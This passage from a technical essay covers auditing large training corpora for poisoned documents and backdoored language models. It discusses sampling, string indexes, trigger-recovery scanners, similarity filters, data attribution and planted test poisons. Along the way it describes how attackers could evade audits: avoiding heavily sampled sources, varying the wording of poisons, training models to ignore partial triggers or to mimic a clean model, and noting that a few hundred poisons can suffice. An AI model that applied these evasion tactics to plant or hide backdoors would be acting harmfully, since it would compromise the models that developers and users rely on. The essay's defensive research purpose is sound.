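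The table shows how well the same 133,000 readings would work if the guess were less accurate. It assumes that the reader recognises every poisoned document, which is optimistic when the poison is a comment about cars.

| Share of the poisons in the suspect 1% | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 1% | 3% |
| None | 0% |

In every row, a uniform random sample of 133,000 documents from the whole corpus would have a 3% chance of including a poisoned document. Even a fairly poor guess about where the poisoned documents are is therefore a large improvement, unless the suspect group contains none.

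An attacker who knows what share of each source the auditor reads, and who can place poisons anywhere, can avoid the suspect sources. Suppose the auditor reads a share d of the documents in each source, with a higher d for suspect ones. If the attacker puts k poisons into a single source, the chance of detection is about 1 − exp(−kd), so the attacker will choose the source with the lowest d. Averaged over all documents, d is n/N, the number of documents read divided by the total, and the lowest d can't be higher than this average. Against such an attacker, the auditor therefore can't guarantee a better chance of detection than a uniform sample gives.

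Real attackers can't place poisons anywhere they like. Someone who can only post comments has to use pages that accept them, even if the auditor reads those pages most. Sampling weights work best when they are highest for the sources that are easiest to poison, since moving to a less closely watched source then takes money or effort. Graf and colleagues warn, for instance, that poison can more easily make up a large share of the text in a language that has little text online. Auditors therefore have reason to read more from such languages than their size would suggest. Keeping the exact weights secret also helps.

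The auditor should still read some documents drawn uniformly from the whole corpus, so that no source is completely safe for an attacker. If this sample has 13,300 documents, a tenth of the number read from suspect sources, it has only a 0.3% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents hidden elsewhere. With 250,000 hidden elsewhere, the chance is 96%. A modest uniform sample is therefore unlikely to catch a small attack outside the suspect sources, but it would probably catch a huge one. It can also show that the weights are wrong, much as the European Union found its recent BSE cases by testing cattle that nobody had reported as suspicious.

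## Targeted audits that start from a clue

An auditor who samples more heavily from suspect sources still depends on chance within each source. A more specific clue, such as a string that every poisoned document contains, can remove chance altogether, because software can list every document with that string, however many there are.

This is consistent with the proof that no method of reading n documents can find a poison with probability above nk/N. The proof assumes that nothing distinguishes the poisons before someone reads them, but a known string does. The software has also already scanned the whole corpus to build its index. In a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisons, the auditor finds every poison by reading 250 search results, while reading 12 million random documents would turn up about three.

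Clues can come from lists of known bad items, the trained model, or a previously confirmed poison. Auditors can also plant harmless poisons to measure how well a search works.

### Known illegal images in LAION-5B

The best evidence that matching works when the targets are very rare comes from a search for illegal images, not poisoned documents. The German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.85 billion links to captioned web images, and developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

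According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly compared exact and perceptual hashes of the images with databases of known illegal ones. They never viewed the material. They reported matches to child-protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed them where possible. The search found 1,008 working links to known or likely CSAM.

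LAION withdrew the dataset and searched it again with longer lists before releasing a cleaned version. LAION (2024) gives these results:

| Who supplied the hashes | Hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links matched more than one list. Counting each link once gives 2,236, or one in 2.6 million, which is only about one and a half times the rate of 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

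About one in 2,600 random samples of 1,000 images would have included one of these links. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, someone would have had to look at 7.8 million images, which would take one person 11 years at ten seconds each. A sample of that size would have contained three of the 2,236 links on average.

The results also depended heavily on the list, and a longer list did not necessarily find more. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes matched fewer than 1% of the links that LAION eventually removed. Thiel's much shorter list matched most of them, presumably because it came from a study of this dataset.

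LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead. But the limit applies only to images on the lists, and the exact hashes LAION used would miss a resized copy of a listed image. Thiel went beyond the lists by searching for images similar to known ones and by running classifiers. Outside parties then verified many of the new candidates.

LAION also used the matches to set a broader filter. Most of the matches had scored above 0.99 on a classifier for unsafe images, so LAION removed every entry that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in its text. This removed 65 million entries, about 29,000 for each known match. That was far too many to investigate, but LAION could discard them all because they made up only 1.1% of the dataset.

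Matching was possible because LAION had hashed all its images in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues warned that someone could replace them with poisoned ones. Auditors of text corpora can keep hashes too, but they have no comparable catalogue of poisons. Child-protection organisations compiled their lists over many years, and the images on them often reappear. An attacker can write new poisons for each attack, and nobody can list them until someone has found one.

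### Searching a text corpus for a string

A known trigger, slogan or web address is the closest equivalent of a hash list for text. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that makes searching for such strings practical in very large corpora. It uses a suffix array, a sorted list that developers also use to remove repeated passages. All occurrences of a string are next to each other in the list, so the software only has to find the first and last.

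The search compares the string with the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. In a single list of five trillion positions, finding each end of the range of matches would take about 43 comparisons. The number of occurrences doesn't affect this search, though retrieving millions of documents would take longer.

The index covers four open corpora with five trillion tokens in total. It takes seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for the sorted list. It can stay on disk during a search, so no AI chips are needed. An index of Dolma 3's final mix would need about 42 terabytes. The software can also search for documents that contain several strings at once, which helps when each string is common by itself.

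String searches fail in three situations:

- **The attacker varied the wording.** A search for one version misses the others, and poisons that share only an opinion may have no useful string in common.

- **The string is too common.** In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was the name Michael. A search for it would return an enormous number of ordinary documents, and the auditor would need a second clue to narrow them down.

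- **The string is not in the corpus.** Bouaziz and colleagues' poisons taught models a secret prompt and response that appeared nowhere in the training data.

### Recovering a trigger from the model

When nobody knows the trigger, the trained model may still contain it. Models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with backdoors often reproduce their poisons especially well. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

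1. **Extract text.** Chat models train on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with something it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.

2. **Look for repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of the largest group. These are the candidates for the trigger.

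3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's answers become more predictable, they differ from its usual answers, and the tokens of the question draw little information from the candidate's tokens. The third sign suggests that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question.

4. **Test the best ten.** If any of the ten changes the model's answers by more than a set amount, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

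In the main test, the backdoor made a model repeat a hostile sentence after a fixed trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code. For one of the five, the string the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

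These are good results for a method that starts without the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The final step also used a different measure for each backdoor, one for repeated answers and one for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to choose a suitable measure or try many.

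The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

All the backdoors in these tests came from fine-tuning. A few hundred poisons in a web corpus may be harder to extract, since they are mixed in with hundreds of millions of other documents. The scanner's prompt also tends to bring out text formatted as a chat, which an ordinary poisoned web page is not. But if the method did recover a trigger planted in pretraining, the auditor could search an index of the corpus for it and find the poisoned documents.

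### When the trigger is a topic

Sampling text from a model can miss rare behaviors, just as sampling a corpus can miss rare documents. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and even that question would not have triggered it.

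About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so if the model had reproduced them in proportion, about 26 of the 512 generated texts would have contained it. Generating more text takes little compute, and at a rate of one in 512, about 1,500 texts would give a 95% chance of at least one related to the backdoor. But the scanner identifies triggers by their repetition, so one or two relevant texts among hundreds of others would not be enough to find one.

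Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the complete scanner. They used a single sampling setting and limited each text to 30 tokens. Their trigger was also an attitude, which people can express in many ways, while Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their method for fixed strings. The experiment is good evidence that memorised text can be a poor clue to a backdoor with a broad trigger, but it doesn't contradict the 36 detections.

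Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different way to find such a backdoor. They fine-tune a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts don't trigger it. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' activity differs.

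When the researchers ranked the 512 generated texts this way, the one about Harry Potter came second, between two texts of meaningless arithmetic or numbers, so an auditor who read the top three would have seen it. In their main test, they ranked 518 groups of prompts, and the relevant groups ranked much higher than chance would predict for all eight backdoored models.

Some of this success may come from the choice of prompts. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. They acknowledge that the method can't find a trigger that is a random string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The method works best when the clean model is closely related to the suspect model. With a clean model from a different family, the relevant groups still ranked above chance, but the ranking was much less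 accurate.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor, the Harry Potter one, which then worked on between 13% and 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it, down from 100%.

A topic is also a less useful search term than an exact string. An auditor who learned that the backdoor concerned Harry Potter could search the corpus for that name, but would find mostly fan fiction, reviews and news.

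Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers. They assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor does and looked for the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

### Trying out candidate triggers

An auditor can also test possible triggers one by one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to compare ways of recovering triggers. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and their backdoors can make a model comply with harmful requests or criticise a particular person, for example. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison.

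The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the candidate list themselves. The test therefore shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but gives little evidence of how likely an auditor is to try it. Llama 3.1, one of the models they used, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A random list of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger only 19% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary, but there are over 16 billion possible two-token triggers, and longer ones are far more numerous.

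Three more sophisticated methods used the model's gradients to search for the trigger but never found it. They instead found strings that worked as jailbreaks, making the model misbehave without using the backdoor.

Jailbreaks also make the simple search less reliable. In one model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it call a harmful message safe. The real trigger ranked first, but its rank was uninformative because so many other tokens had the same effect. In another case, 344 other tokens ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues could separate most triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how the input affected the parts of the model that normally produce the safe behaviour. Real triggers usually suppressed the connection between the input and these parts more strongly than jailbreaks did.

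Triggers based on meaning were easier to get close to by guessing. One backdoor responded to phrases associated with Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried a list of well-known politicians would probably have noticed something wrong even if Biden wasn't on it.

The researchers also found that some backdoors changed the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to ten percentage points. They suggest treating such changes as a warning of a possible backdoor. But they measured the changes against a clean model with otherwise identical training, and the auditor in their scenario doesn't have one. The poisons also made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, so the effect could be much smaller for a few hundred poisons in pretraining.

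### From one confirmed poison to the rest

An auditor who has confirmed one poisoned document can use an index to list all the others that share a string with it. To find those that don't, the auditor needs a measure of similarity.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this idea on images. Their method starts with a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned or clean. It uses a model trained on a separate dataset to place similar images close together, and then estimates the probability that each unverified image is a poison:

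p = Σ exp(τ·sim_j)·g_j / Σ exp(τ·sim_j).

Both sums run over the verified images. For each image j, sim_j is its similarity to the new image, from −1 to 1, and g_j is 1 if image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how much extra weight the most similar images receive. SAGE removes the new image if p is at least 0.5.

Two verified poisons can outweigh 20 verified clean images, but only if a new image is much more similar to the poisons. Suppose τ is 10 and the new image has a similarity of 0.5 to all the clean images. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.9, p is 0.85 and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to both poisons is only 0.7, p is 0.42 and SAGE keeps it.

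The researchers used exactly this number of verified examples for CIFAR-10. They tried three attacks that aim to change the answer for a single picture, each at three strengths:

| Dataset | Images | Poisons | Poisons removed, on average | Clean images removed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine settings | 50,000 | 500 | 480–500 | 272–506 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one setting | 100,000 | 250 | 126 | 61 |

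On CIFAR-10, 35% to 51% of the images removed were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% after cleaning. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but with 20 trials that is a drop from six successes to two, which could easily be chance.

SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Their success rates fell from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

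The choice of verified clean images also mattered. In one comparison, SAGE removed around 200 clean images when the verified ones came equally from all ten classes, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when the researchers picked them without regard to class. A small set of clean documents that represents a whole web corpus would be much harder to choose, because the corpus has no neat set of classes.

Rare poisons would also be hard to separate from false positives. On CIFAR-10, SAGE wrongly removed between 0.5% and 1% of the clean images. At the same rates, it would flag between five and ten million clean documents in a corpus of a billion. A developer could discard everything flagged, but nobody could read it all to find the poisons. A search for a rare trigger, by contrast, may return almost only poisons.

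Discarding the flagged documents might not be enough either. If SAGE caught only half the poisons, as it did on Tiny ImageNet, 124 of 250 would remain, which might still be enough to implant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

SAGE also needs someone to find the first poisons. At CIFAR-10's poison rate of 1%, an expert would find two after inspecting about 200 random images. With 250 poisons in a billion documents, finding two would take inspecting about eight million documents. The expert must also recognise them, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered images and correct labels. In a web corpus, the expert will therefore probably have to find the first poisons through a tip, a known signature or the model's behaviour.

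An attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this might make them less effective. Han and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental threat to their method, but they haven't tested it.

### Tracing behaviour back to documents

Sometimes the only clue is something odd that the model wrote. An auditor can then try to trace it to the documents responsible, which is called data attribution. Whether this works on a whole corpus depends on what the auditor is looking for.

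Searching for exact wording works well at that scale. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses an infini-gram index to find passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. This could expose a poisoned document that taught the model a distinctive false claim. It would be much less useful for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, because the model outputs random gibberish that doesn't match the gibberish in the poisoned documents. The auditor would need to search for the trigger instead.

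A document whose wording matches a suspicious output didn't necessarily cause it, since the model may have learned the same thing elsewhere. To show that it did, an auditor would have to remove the document, retrain the model and see what changed. Retraining for every document in a web corpus is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect. A common approach compares the weight change that each document would cause with the change that would make the suspicious output more likely.

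Even with the approximation, computing the change for every document in a corpus takes about as many operations as training the model on that corpus once. A developer could do this once and store compressed results for later searches, but few outside auditors could afford the computation.

Redundant poisons are a more basic problem. Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisons when 250 would have been enough. Removing any one of them leaves 499, and the backdoor still works, so each poison seems to have almost no effect. An auditor would have to measure the effect of removing a whole group, but doesn't know which documents belong to it. Clean documents can also contribute to a backdoor, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, so tracing might lead to pages that nobody planted.

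Tracing exact wording is therefore practical for corpora of trillions of tokens. There is much less reason to expect influence tracing to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

### Planted test poisons

An auditor needs to know the sensitivity of each of these searches, and of human readers and filters too. The most direct way to measure it is to plant harmless poisons in a copy of the corpus and count how many the inspection finds.

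Suppose the auditor plants 300 poisoned documents and the inspection catches all of them. If its sensitivity were s, the chance of this would be s³⁰⁰, which is 5% when s is 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.990, and smaller for any lower s. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is above 99%. The rule of three, applied this time to missed poisons instead of poisoned documents, gives the same result, a miss rate of at most about 3/300, or 1%.

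If the inspection caught all of 30 planted poisons, that would show only that its sensitivity is at least about 90%. Catching all of 3,000 would raise that lower bound to 99.9%. If the inspection caught 270 of 300, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 93%.

An auditor can plant poisons to test readers without having them read millions of documents. The auditor can calculate the chance that a random sample contains a poison, so only the reader's sensitivity needs measuring. The auditor could measure it by mixing 300 test poisons into the reader's normal work. The reader shouldn't know how many there are or when to expect them, because people who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

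To measure the sensitivity of the whole process, the auditor has to plant the poisons at its beginning. Hughes and colleagues added the trigger to their search's list of candidates, so they measured how well the search recognises a trigger but skipped the harder task of finding one. Similarly, an auditor who adds poisons after deduplication can't tell how many of them deduplication would have removed.

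The result applies only to poisons like those the auditor planted. A filter might catch all 300 documents with gibberish after a trigger and miss every planted opinion about a car company. Planting several kinds of poison helps, but splitting 300 equally among ten kinds leaves 30 of each, enough to establish a sensitivity of about 90% per kind. Even 3,000 poisons would provide no evidence about an eleventh kind. It is therefore better if people who didn't design the inspection write the test poisons, ideally while trying to evade it.

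The auditor must also keep a list of the planted documents and make sure that none of them reaches the real training run. If 300 test poisons with the same trigger stayed in the corpus, they would outnumber the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor.
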